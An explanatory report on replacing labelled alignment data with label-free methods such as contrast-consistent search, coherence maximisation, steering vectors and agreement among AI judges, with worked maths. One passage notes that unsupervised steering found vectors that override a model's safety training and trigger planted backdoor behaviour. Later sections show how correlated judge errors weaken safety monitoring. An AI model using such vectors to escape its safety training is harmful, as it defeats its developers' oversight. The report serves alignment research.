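# When label-free control of language models can replace labelled alignment data

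## What labels contribute to training and steering a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests. Developers have mostly used labels to teach it to do so. A label is a judgement about an example that comes from a source outside the method, such as "this claim is false", "this reply is unsafe" or "this answer is better than that one".

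Labels cost money, and on hard enough tasks people cannot supply correct ones. Researchers have therefore tried label-free methods, which use no labelled examples of the target concept, on the assumption that pretraining has already built usable structure into the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of further training changing how a model presents a fact it already had. The book compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the right name and then moves on to state governors, executive orders and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

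Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. Lambert thinks elicitation describes light further training better than it describes the compute-heavy training of the newest models. His caveat matters more for label-free methods than for labelled ones because label-free methods depend almost entirely on elicitation.

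### The labelled routes to control

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model with labels. People write prompts and good replies, and developers continue the model's next-word training on these pairs until it answers in the same manner. They can adjust every weight, or they can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers between them and adds their product to the original. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training but not the need for examples, and it works equally well with labelled and label-free objectives.

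Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, so a second method has annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, to predict these choices. The probability that reply A beats reply B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. Each preference also gives limited information about quality because, as Lambert points out, the chosen reply only has to be better than the other,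 and both may be wrong.

Researchers can also use labels to read information from a model without changing it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can predict, for example, whether a claim is true, using the numbers inside the model as the model processes the claim. To train this probe, a researcher needs claims labelled true or false.

### Activations, directions and the steering formula

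A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at every layer, one list for each position in the text. Llama 3.1 8B, one of four models studied in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. We can treat each list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space whose strength in an activation may track a concept such as truth or flattery. A probe measures that strength by projecting the activation onto the vector.

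Steering uses a direction to write instead of read. While the model generates text, one adds the vector to its activations at some layer:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector, a the strength, and h' the activation that the later layers receive. Steering this way doesn't change the model's weights. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form, with a positive strength to push the model towards a behaviour and a negative one to push it away.

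Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a researcher records two flattering replies at (3, 6) and (3, 0) and two frank replies at (1, 6) and (1, 0). The flattering replies average (3, 3) and the frank ones (1, 3), so the difference in means is v = (2, 0). If a new reply starts out flattering, at h = (3, 4), steering with a = −1 gives h' = (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4). The first number drops to the frank level, and the second, which is unrelated to flattery, does not change. With a = −3 the result is (−3, 4), far from anything in the data. In a real model, a change that large can damage general ability, so Raj chose strengths under an explicit limit on lost benchmark accuracy.

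Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer this vector. If a single vector v is added to the activations of all examples without a behaviour (h₋), the average of h₊ − h₋ is the choice that brings them closest to their partners with the behaviour (h₊), measured by the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². This is because a mean minimises squared deviations. The result concerns distances between activations, so whether the model's behaviour also changes has to be tested separately.

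### Finding a direction without labels

The labels in the toy case only sorted four points into two groups. Without them, the researcher has just the points (3, 6), (3, 0), (1, 6) and (1, 0). A common way to choose a direction without labels is to take the first principal component, the direction along which the points vary most. These points centre on (2, 3). Each point's first number differs from the centre by 1 and its second by 3, so the variances are 1 and 9, and the first principal component is (0, 1). This is at right angles to the direction that separates flattery from frankness. If the second number tracked the length of the reply, the method would have found a direction for length.

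Im and Li found the same problem in real activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The direction separating examples with and without the behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one given by principal components. Even if a component lay along the correct line, the data would not determine which end corresponded to the behaviour, since (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line.

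A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as a network that turns an activation x into a longer list z, rebuilds x from z, and is penalised for each entry of z that is not zero. One version minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because few entries can be active at once, each entry, or feature, tends to represent a single recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Training needs no labels, but researchers usually name the features afterwards by showing a language model texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that do not, and asking what the first group has in common.

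Other methods search for directions that have some effect on the model, without specifying a concept in advance. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a vector at an early layer and train it only to maximise the change in later activations. Using a single prompt, they found vectors that overrode a model's safety training and others that triggered behaviour previously planted in it.

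The post *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a similar search that uses LoRA add-ons instead of vectors, each trained to make the model behave in a new way. Five of the 20 add-ons corresponded to a steering vector that a person could interpret, and someone still had to identify those five.

### A scale of supervision

"With labels" and "without labels" are the ends of a scale, and most methods fall between them. The table shows what people supply at each level when the task is to mark solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong.

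| Level | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A pile of text, with no statement of what to look for |
| Task description | A sentence such as "this solution is correct", perhaps with a logical rule |
| Contrast pairs | Each solution twice, once followed by Yes and once by No, with no mark for the right one |
| Labels on easy examples | True or false marks on simple number comparisons, in the hope that the result carries over |
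| Weak labels | Marks from a source known to make mistakes, such as a hurried annotator or a smaller model |
| Gold labels | Marks that the experimenter treats as correct |

Contrast pairs cause the most confusion, because the term covers both unlabelled and labelled pairs. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give opposite and confident answers to a claim and its negation, without labels showing which is right. Steering research mostly uses pairs in which one reply has been identified as showing the behaviour and the other as not showing it. Each of these pairs carries a label, even if it was easy to write. According to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), almost all activation steering methods need such positive and negative samples.

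The method Hundia and colleagues used for free-text answers is a borderline case. They instructed a model to show a behaviour, then to show the opposite, and used the two replies as a pair. The instruction serves as the label for each reply, so the label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled number comparisons and applied it to solutions of mathematics word problems. This approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, makes sense when people can check only the simple cases.

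Weak and gold labels differ less sharply than their names suggest. A label is called gold because of its role in an experiment, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. In one dataset that Wen and colleagues used, each training label came from one annotator, and each gold test label came from a majority vote of four people.

Language models can also produce labels. For mathematics, Wen and colleagues built part of their gold standard by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each step of a solution against a reference. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the contrast pairs for a steering benchmark, professional annotators to review them, and another model to score the steered replies. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method, uses a language model to choose which of two replies better fits a written principle,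 then trains on those choices. These judgements all count as labels because they come from outside the method that uses them.

Replacing people with an AI judge also changes the price of labels and the kind of errors they contain. Lambert puts the price of a human preference at a dollar or more and an AI one at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Human errors are more often random, while AI errors are more often systematic, recurring on the same kind of example. Collecting more data averages out random errors but doesn't reduce systematic ones.

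### Where human judgement comes back in

Methods described as label-free still depend on human decisions. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. People supply the claim to be judged, such as that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. They also supply a consistency rule, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true. Both inputs define what the method searches for, though neither is a label on an example.

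Choosing the sign of a direction is another such decision. For their label-free probes, Canavan and colleagues picked whichever sign gave the higher AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which takes labels to compute. Flipping a probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so choosing the sign on the test data ensures that the reported score is never below 0.5. A lie detector with the wrong sign would flag true statements and pass lies. The sign is only one bit of information, though, and a few labelled examples would usually be enough to determine it.

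Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose the layer, taking the one where CCS did best on an ordinary mathematics benchmark. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers in earlier steering work commonly computed candidate vectors across layers and text positions, then chose by hand the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect.

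Steering requires choosing a strength as well as a layer, which multiplies the number of settings to test. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour, and a person or an automated judge has to assess the output of every run. They also found that they could test only the three layers where the two halves of the contrast pairs lie furthest apart relative to their spread. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 97% of the best possible gain with 15 runs. But the separation is measured on labelled pairs, so a label-free method could not use this shortcut as it stands.

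Finally, labels help researchers check whether a method works. A researcher who reports that a label-free method works has compared its answers with labels or had a judge read its outputs.

The term "label-free" is still meaningful. Supplying a sentence, a rule, a sign and a couple of settings takes far less work than making thousands of judgements, and that work does not grow with the dataset. But a comparison that tunes one method on a labelled set and calls the method unsupervised overstates what the method can do where no such set exists.

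### Three safety goals

How much labels matter depends on the developer's goal. A developer may want to detect a known fault, such as a false statement or a malicious command, or to change a known behaviour, for instance to make a model flatter its users less. A third goal is to discover behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

Peng and colleagues distinguish detection and steering, where a person names a concept and the method acts on it, from discovery, where the method produces the concept. Anyone who can name a fault can usually write down examples of it, so label-free methods for detection and steering compete with labelled ones. Discovery has no labelled alternative at the outset, because nobody can label examples of something they have not imagined. The post on discovering steering vectors notes that researchers ordinarily find an honesty vector because they went looking for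 honesty.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans, in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, extract a direction for gender without labelled data and use it to measure and change bias. The researchers still chose the concept, so this method belongs with steering a known behaviour.

### Why labels may be missing or wrong

For the two goals where the concept is known, the main reason to give up labels is that good ones are often unavailable. Some tasks are too hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues simulated such a task with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy, while the model reached about 80% with either gold labels or labels that ICM had generated. Using the annotators' labels would have hidden much of the model's ability.

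Annotators also make mistakes on tasks they are able to judge, and their mistakes lean in the same direction. Lambert lists several biases in preference data: people favour long answers, let the opening of a reply sway them, and like to hear their own views repeated. When every available judge shares one of these biases, their agreement is no evidence against it, and hiring more of the same judges will not expose it.

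Labels are also hard to collect for rare events. Canavan and colleagues built training sets of computer commands in which 99% or even 100% were safe, reasoning that real collections look like that. At 99%, a thousand commands drawn at random contain about ten malicious ones, and somebody must label all thousand to find them. Rarity hurts label-free methods too, because a pattern that hardly appears in the data is hard for them to find.

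Some questions have no correct label. For example, it would be wrong to label a political value statement either true or false. Canavan and colleagues mixed such statements with mathematics problems to test whether methods would assign lower confidence to their answers on the statements.

### What would count as replacing labels

A label-free method can replace labels for a given goal if it passes three tests. The first is that it performs as well as labels do. Whether it does depends on the labels used for comparison. Gold labels are harder to match than the labels a developer could actually buy, which ICM beat by about 20 points on the blog posts.

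The second test is whether a label-free method is as robust as a labelled one. A method may do well on a tidy benchmark but fail when the data contain a more conspicuous pattern than the one wanted, or when nearly every example is of one kind. The label-free method only has to match labelled methods, because they are fragile too. Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering with labelled pairs works on average, but its effect varies from one example to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. Raj found that steering settings that had passed three chosen benchmarks could still damage abilities those benchmarks did not cover.

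The third test is whether a developer can tell when the method has failed. Wen and colleagues gave ICM a task it could not do. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they always labelled that poem as the better one. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers could detect this failure because they had the correct labels. Without them, ICM would still have returned a complete set of labels, with no sign that they were useless. A developer with trustworthy labels can hold some back to measure accuracy, but a label-free method needs either another way to detect failure or a small set of labels reserved for checking.

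## Theory: what unlabelled data can and cannot determine

Wen and colleagues noticed that ICM's labels for the poems about the sun were useless only because they already had the correct ones. A better algorithm might not have helped. Several mathematical results describe two situations in which the unlabelled data are identical but the correct answers differ, so any calculation on those data must give wrong answers in at least one of them. CCS is the easiest method to analyse this way because its objective fits on one line.

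### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS to get yes-or-no answers from a model's activations when its written answers may be false. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure few other features share, in that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

In each contrast pair, x⁺ answers a question Yes and x⁻ answers it No, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the model's activations at the end of each text. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. CCS tries to remove the more obvious difference, the last word, by subtracting the mean of all the Yes activations from each Yes activation and doing the same for the No group.

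Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the last word (5 for Yes, −5 for No), and the second depends on whether the answer is true (1) or false (−1). The cat question gives (5, 1) for Yes and (−5, −1) for No. "Is 22+59=237?", whose answer is No, gives (5, −1) for Yes and (−5, 1) for No. The mean is (5, 0) for the Yes group and (−5, 0) for the No group. Subtracting each group's mean removes the difference between Yes and No but keeps the difference between true and false, so the cat pair becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the arithmetic pair becomes (0, −1) and (0, 1).

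CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by always outputting 0.5. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to zero, but a probe could minimise that term alone by calling everything false. If a probe gives 0.9 to the Yes text and 0.2 to the No text, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe stuck at 0.5. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives 0.85, and compares the result with 0.5.

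### Why the loss cannot single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss accepts every yes-or-no feature of the questions, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. Let h be such a feature, with value 1 or 0 for each question. It could be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Now take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

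[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The second term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can achieve a lower loss. The probe's averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which is exactly the arbitrary feature.

A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible features of this kind, and each has the same loss as the truth. One of them equals 1 for every question, which corresponds to always answering Yes. The mean subtraction is meant to remove that feature.

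A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for intermediate values, using a corrected version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike. For any trained probe and any subset of the questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of each chosen question reverses the answers to those questions without changing this corrected loss. In the example above, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the first term stays at 0.01. The second term of the original loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near 0.

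The sign ambiguity is the special case in which the answer to every question is reversed. If h is the truth, 1 − h is its opposite, and both have zero loss, so CCS, like principal component analysis, does not determine the sign. Burns and colleagues chose the sign that scored better against the correct answers.

They also described a way to settle the sign without labels, using two statements that the probe puts in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth and falsehood, one statement is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that receives the "and" statement is therefore the false group. This works because swapping true and false changes the results of "and" and "or" but leaves the CCS loss unchanged. The method requires the model to represent the truth of compound statements, and it assumes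 that the probe has already found truth. If the probe has instead found what some other person believes, the same test will correctly identify what that person believes to be false.

### The reply from learning bias

The theorem shows that bad probes with perfect scores exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training finds them. Training a linear probe on real activations favours some solutions over others, and a probe that tracks truth might be among the favoured ones.

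This reply is partly right. A linear probe cannot use just any feature of the question. A word that appears in both texts of a pair may add the same amount to both activations, and the probe needs a feature that shifts them in opposite directions. Requiring the probe to work on new questions also rules out random labellings, but not systematic features that differ within each pair, such as whether the answer given matches the opinion of a person mentioned in the text.

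Burns and colleagues argued that truth is salient, meaning that it stands out strongly in the activations. They could often find a good direction from very few pairs. They also tried a method without the consistency loss, using the first principal component of the differences between the two activations in each pair. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. This supports the claim that truth was salient in their datasets, but it also suggests that the logical argument for CCS explains little of its success, since a method that only looks for the largest variation does almost as well.

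The reply therefore holds only if several things are true of the model and the data. Burns and colleagues say that the model must be able to judge whether the statement is true and must actually do so as it reads. Some direction in its activations must separate true statements from false ones. Truth must also be the most salient difference left after the mean subtraction, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies as an implicit assumption of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues violated this assumption by adding a character's opinion to each text, and the probes then mostly detected the opinion. All these conditions must hold on the data where the developer wants to use the probe. Success on labelled benchmarks is some evidence that they do, but low loss on the new data is not, because a probe for the wrong feature can also have low loss.

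Adding more consistency rules may not be enough to identify a model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because doing so helps to predict what they write. A coherent set of beliefs obeys the rules of logic even when the beliefs are false. Farquhar and colleagues report a reply from Burns, the lead author of the CCS work, that only a few features would pass such tests, so one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They doubt that the list would be short. If it were, a few labels could identify the right feature. With 16 candidates, four correct labels would be enough if each fell on a question that split the remaining candidates in half.

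*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the learning-bias reply. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns jointly to a whole set of answers. ICM maximises a closely related quantity. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Considered separately, mustard is likelier than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Mayonnaise on both is still the most coherent pair of answers, because no other combination has a higher joint probability.

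A coherent set of answers is also one that the model can describe in few bits, and statistical theory has long used short descriptions to prevent overfitting. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a learner that has N labelled examples and also penalises long descriptions. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N],

where G is about twice the number of bits that the model needs to describe the correct answers. The guarantee is better when the correct answers seem natural to the model, which is why a pretrained model is a good starting point. But N counts labels, and with none the formula guarantees nothing. It is also conservative. If the correct answers take 100 bits, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 41,000 labels.

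Qiu and colleagues say that pretraining provides the missing supervision. They offer only a conjecture, with a heuristic argument, for when maximising coherence without labels matches the labelled procedure. Their theory therefore makes the learning-bias reply more precise but keeps its main assumption. Coherence favours truth when true answers are the easiest for the model to describe together. If the training text consistently repeats a misconception, the misconception may be easier to describe than the truth.

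### When agreement reveals accuracy

Agreement among several judges can provide more information than a single consistency rule. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each judge's error rate from votes alone. Their method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, so one judge's error on an item doesn't make another's more or less likely.

Three judges are enough to see why this works. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on true and false items. For judge i with accuracy aᵢ, let bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, so a guesser has b = 0 and a perfect judge has b = 1. For a pair of judges, let cᵢⱼ be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. Independence implies that c₁₂ = b₁b₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Three agreement rates therefore give three equations for three unknowns, and

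b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b₁² = 0.64 and b₁ = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, all without using any correct answers. But b₁ could also be −0.8, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the votes equally well. We have to assume that the judges do better than chance, which settles the sign that CCS leaves open.

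Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, turned this idea into a way to build training sets. Instead of labelling examples, an expert writes short programs called labelling functions that vote for or against a label, or abstain. To find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one function might look up the pair in a database and another might search for the word "causes". The method finds the accuracies of the functions that make the observed votes most probable, then trains a model on the resulting probabilistic labels.

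Ratner and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at the same rate with unlabelled examples as with labelled ones, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the statistical model of the votes is correct and that, once the votes are known, an example's other features carry no further information about its label. The basic version also assumes that the functions err independently and have accuracies between 80% and 90%. Experts can relax the independence assumption by declaring which functions depend on each other, such as two that use the same database, but they have to know about the dependence.

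*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reported a system based on this approach whose models came within 3.6% on average of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. The experts gave no labels, but they chose functions they had reason to think were informative, and that choice supplied much of the information that labels would otherwise provide.

### Judges who share a belief

If judges' errors are not independent, the same agreement rate can go with lower accuracy. Two judges who are each 80% accurate and err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Now suppose two judges share a belief, such as that longer answers are better. Each follows it on 80% of items, independently of the other, and says the opposite on the rest. They also agree on 68% of items. If the belief is wrong on 30% of items, each judge is right when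 it follows the belief where it is correct or departs from it where it is wrong. Each judge's accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

| | Independent judges | Judges with a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 62% |
| Accuracy of a majority of nine such judges | 98% | 69% |

Adding judges does not help to tell the cases apart. As long as the belief and the truth have the same proportion of yes answers, each pattern of votes has the same probability in both cases, however many judges there are. Dawid and Skene's method would report 80% accuracy in both, because it can estimate only how closely the judges follow whatever they have in common. If they have the belief in common, a larger panel would match it more closely, and its accuracy would approach 70% instead of 100%.

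Votes still provide some information about error rates without any assumption that judges err independently. If two judges disagree on 32% of yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 16%. But agreement cannot prove that judges make no mistakes, because both can be wrong on the same item. This matters for safety monitoring, where a developer mostly wants reassurance that errors are rare.

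Language models used as judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of replies. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of ten smaller open-weight judges were less correlated, at 0.21 on average. The ten judges provide as much statistical information as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three as much as about 1.4, according to the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

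*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even larger loss of information with nine judges from seven model families. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, when all nine judges agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time, while independent errors would predict 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though some of these may have been matters of interpretation, since answers were judged against the majority view of 100 annotators who often disagreed. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they had access to the correct answers.

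Both studies needed reference labels to measure the dependence. Hossain and colleagues also tried to choose a voting rule from label-free statistics of the votes. In 22 of 24 comparisons, this method failed to come within half a percentage point of one that used the true pattern of errors. They recommend checking for shared mistakes on a small trusted set (about 100 examples in their experiments) before relying on a panel.

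### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Developers often use judges to train another model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) asks whether unlabelled data can show when such training helps. The paper calls the judges supervisors and the trained model the student. Supervisors give numerical scores, and error is the average squared distance from the correct score.

In their example, each input has three features u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the average square of au + bz + cv is a² + b² + c². The two supervisors give the scores

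g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The student can represent u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The correct score f is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. A researcher without labels sees the inputs, the supervisors' scores and any students trained on those scores, all of which are the same in both worlds.

If f = u/2 + v, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, an error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its score for v is exactly right, but the student drops v and so is off by 1.5u + z − v, an error of 4.25. If f = −(u/2 + v), supervisor 1 is off by 2.5u + z + 2v, an error of 11.25. Its score for v has the wrong sign, so dropping v reduces the student's error to 8.25.

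| | f = u/2 + v | f = −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of the student trained on it | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

A student trained on supervisor 1 therefore does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Without labels, any rule for deciding whether to train is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A positive gain means only that the student beats its own supervisor. In the first world, the student trained on supervisor 2 has a gain of 3, but its error is 8.25, almost twice that of the student trained on supervisor 1.

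The best mixture of supervisors also depends on which world is the real one. The student's error is 2 with the right weights and 3 with the weights meant for the other world. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, so a cautious researcher who uses them gets only 0.25 more error than with the best weights. The example rules out a method that always makes the best choice, but not one that does reasonably well.

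The problem is general because adding any function to the correct score and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the supervisors' scores unchanged. Disagreement therefore shows how the supervisors' errors differ but does not reveal the error they have in common, which is the numerical version of the shared belief.

### What anchor labels add

Li and Cai then work out what is missing, and it is much less than the whole function f. The gain from supervisor 1 can be written as

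E[g₁²] − E[s₁²] − 2E[f·(g₁ − s₁)],

where s₁ is the student's score and E means the average over inputs. The first two averages are 6 and 5, and no labels are needed to compute them. The student drops exactly v, so the gain is 1 − 2E[f·v]. The only unknown is E[f·v], which is 1 in one world and −1 in the other.

A small set of trusted labels, called anchor labels, supplies that number. The researcher multiplies each anchor label by v and averages the products. If the labels are exact and only these two worlds are possible, one anchor is enough, because the product is 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second. If each label has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, about 16 anchors reduce the chance of picking the wrong world to roughly 3%.

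Choosing the weights depends on a different unknown, here E[f·u]. With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 such unknowns, regardless of how many parameters the student has. The expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to the number of these unknowns divided by the number of anchors. In Li and Cai's simulations, keeping the chance of any wrong decision about gains to 10% took 175 anchors for two unrelated decisions and 749 for 256. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown, 100 to 110 anchors were enough, however many decisions there were.

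A few labels are also enough in the shared-belief example. Suppose a researcher checks the majority vote of the nine judges on 20 randomly chosen items. The vote would be wrong on 0.4 items on average if the judges were independent, and on about 6 if they shared the belief. If the researcher concludes that the judges share the belief when there are three or more errors, and that they are independent otherwise, the conclusion will be wrong about 3% of the time when the belief exists and less than 1% of the time when it doesn't. Distinguishing between the few explanations that fit the unlabelled data takes far fewer labels than learning the task from scratch.

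Li and Cai's exact results cover squared error and students whose output depends linearly on their training labels, such as a linear model trained on frozen activations. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear in this sense, and all their experiments are synthetic. These limits affect the remedy more than the impossibility result, because even a more complicated student cannot distinguish two worlds that give it identical data. For such a student, though, the list of missing numbers may be longer, and the estimates of how many anchors it needs may not hold.

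A random sample of anchors can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a sample of 200 anchors contains no example of it 82% of the time. Li and Cai show that such rare cases can dominate the remaining error when their stakes are high enough. The theory also assumes that errors in the anchor labels average to zero on every kind of input. Anchors written by people who share the judges' belief about long answers would break this assumption and confirm the judges' mistakes.

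## Theory: which label errors a trained model inherits

The damage that wrong labels do to a model depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether the model can predict which ones are wrong. Suppose a developer has thousands of comments marked abusive or harmless, and a careless annotator has flipped 20% of the marks at random. Take a group of comments that look alike to the model, and let p be the share of them that really are abusive. The share marked abusive is

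0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is above one half exactly when p is. The most accurate prediction for each group is therefore the same as with perfect labels, and a model with enough data will find it. The flips do make learning slower. They shrink every difference between groups to 60% of its true size, so measuring a difference equally precisely takes at least 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

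Now suppose the annotators are careful but misread one dialect. Comments in that dialect make up 10% of the data, and 90% of them are mislabelled. Only 9% of all labels are wrong, fewer than half as many as before, but a model that recognises the dialect fits these labels best by giving the wrong answer to every comment written in it.

| | Random flips | Errors on one dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 9% |
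| Error of the model that fits the labels best | 0% | 10% |
| That model's agreement with new labels of the same kind | 80% | 99% |
| A perfect model's agreement with the same new labels | 80% | 91% |

The table assumes that a comment's text determines the correct answer. Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the failure on the dialect, because the failing model would score 99% and a perfect model only 91%. Training on more of these labels would only increase the model's confidence in its wrong answers. If a model could not distinguish the dialect from other text, the errors would look random to it and the correct labels would outweigh them. The errors a model inherits therefore depend on the model as well as the labels.

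### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers, including the lead author of the CCS work, tested whether a strong model can outperform the labels it learns from. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on gold labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on gold labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

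(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In a small experiment with images, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 41.5%.

The language models in the study came from the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, but most later theory tries to explain these results. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the performance gap. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which is closer to what alignment needs, students usually recovered only about 10%.

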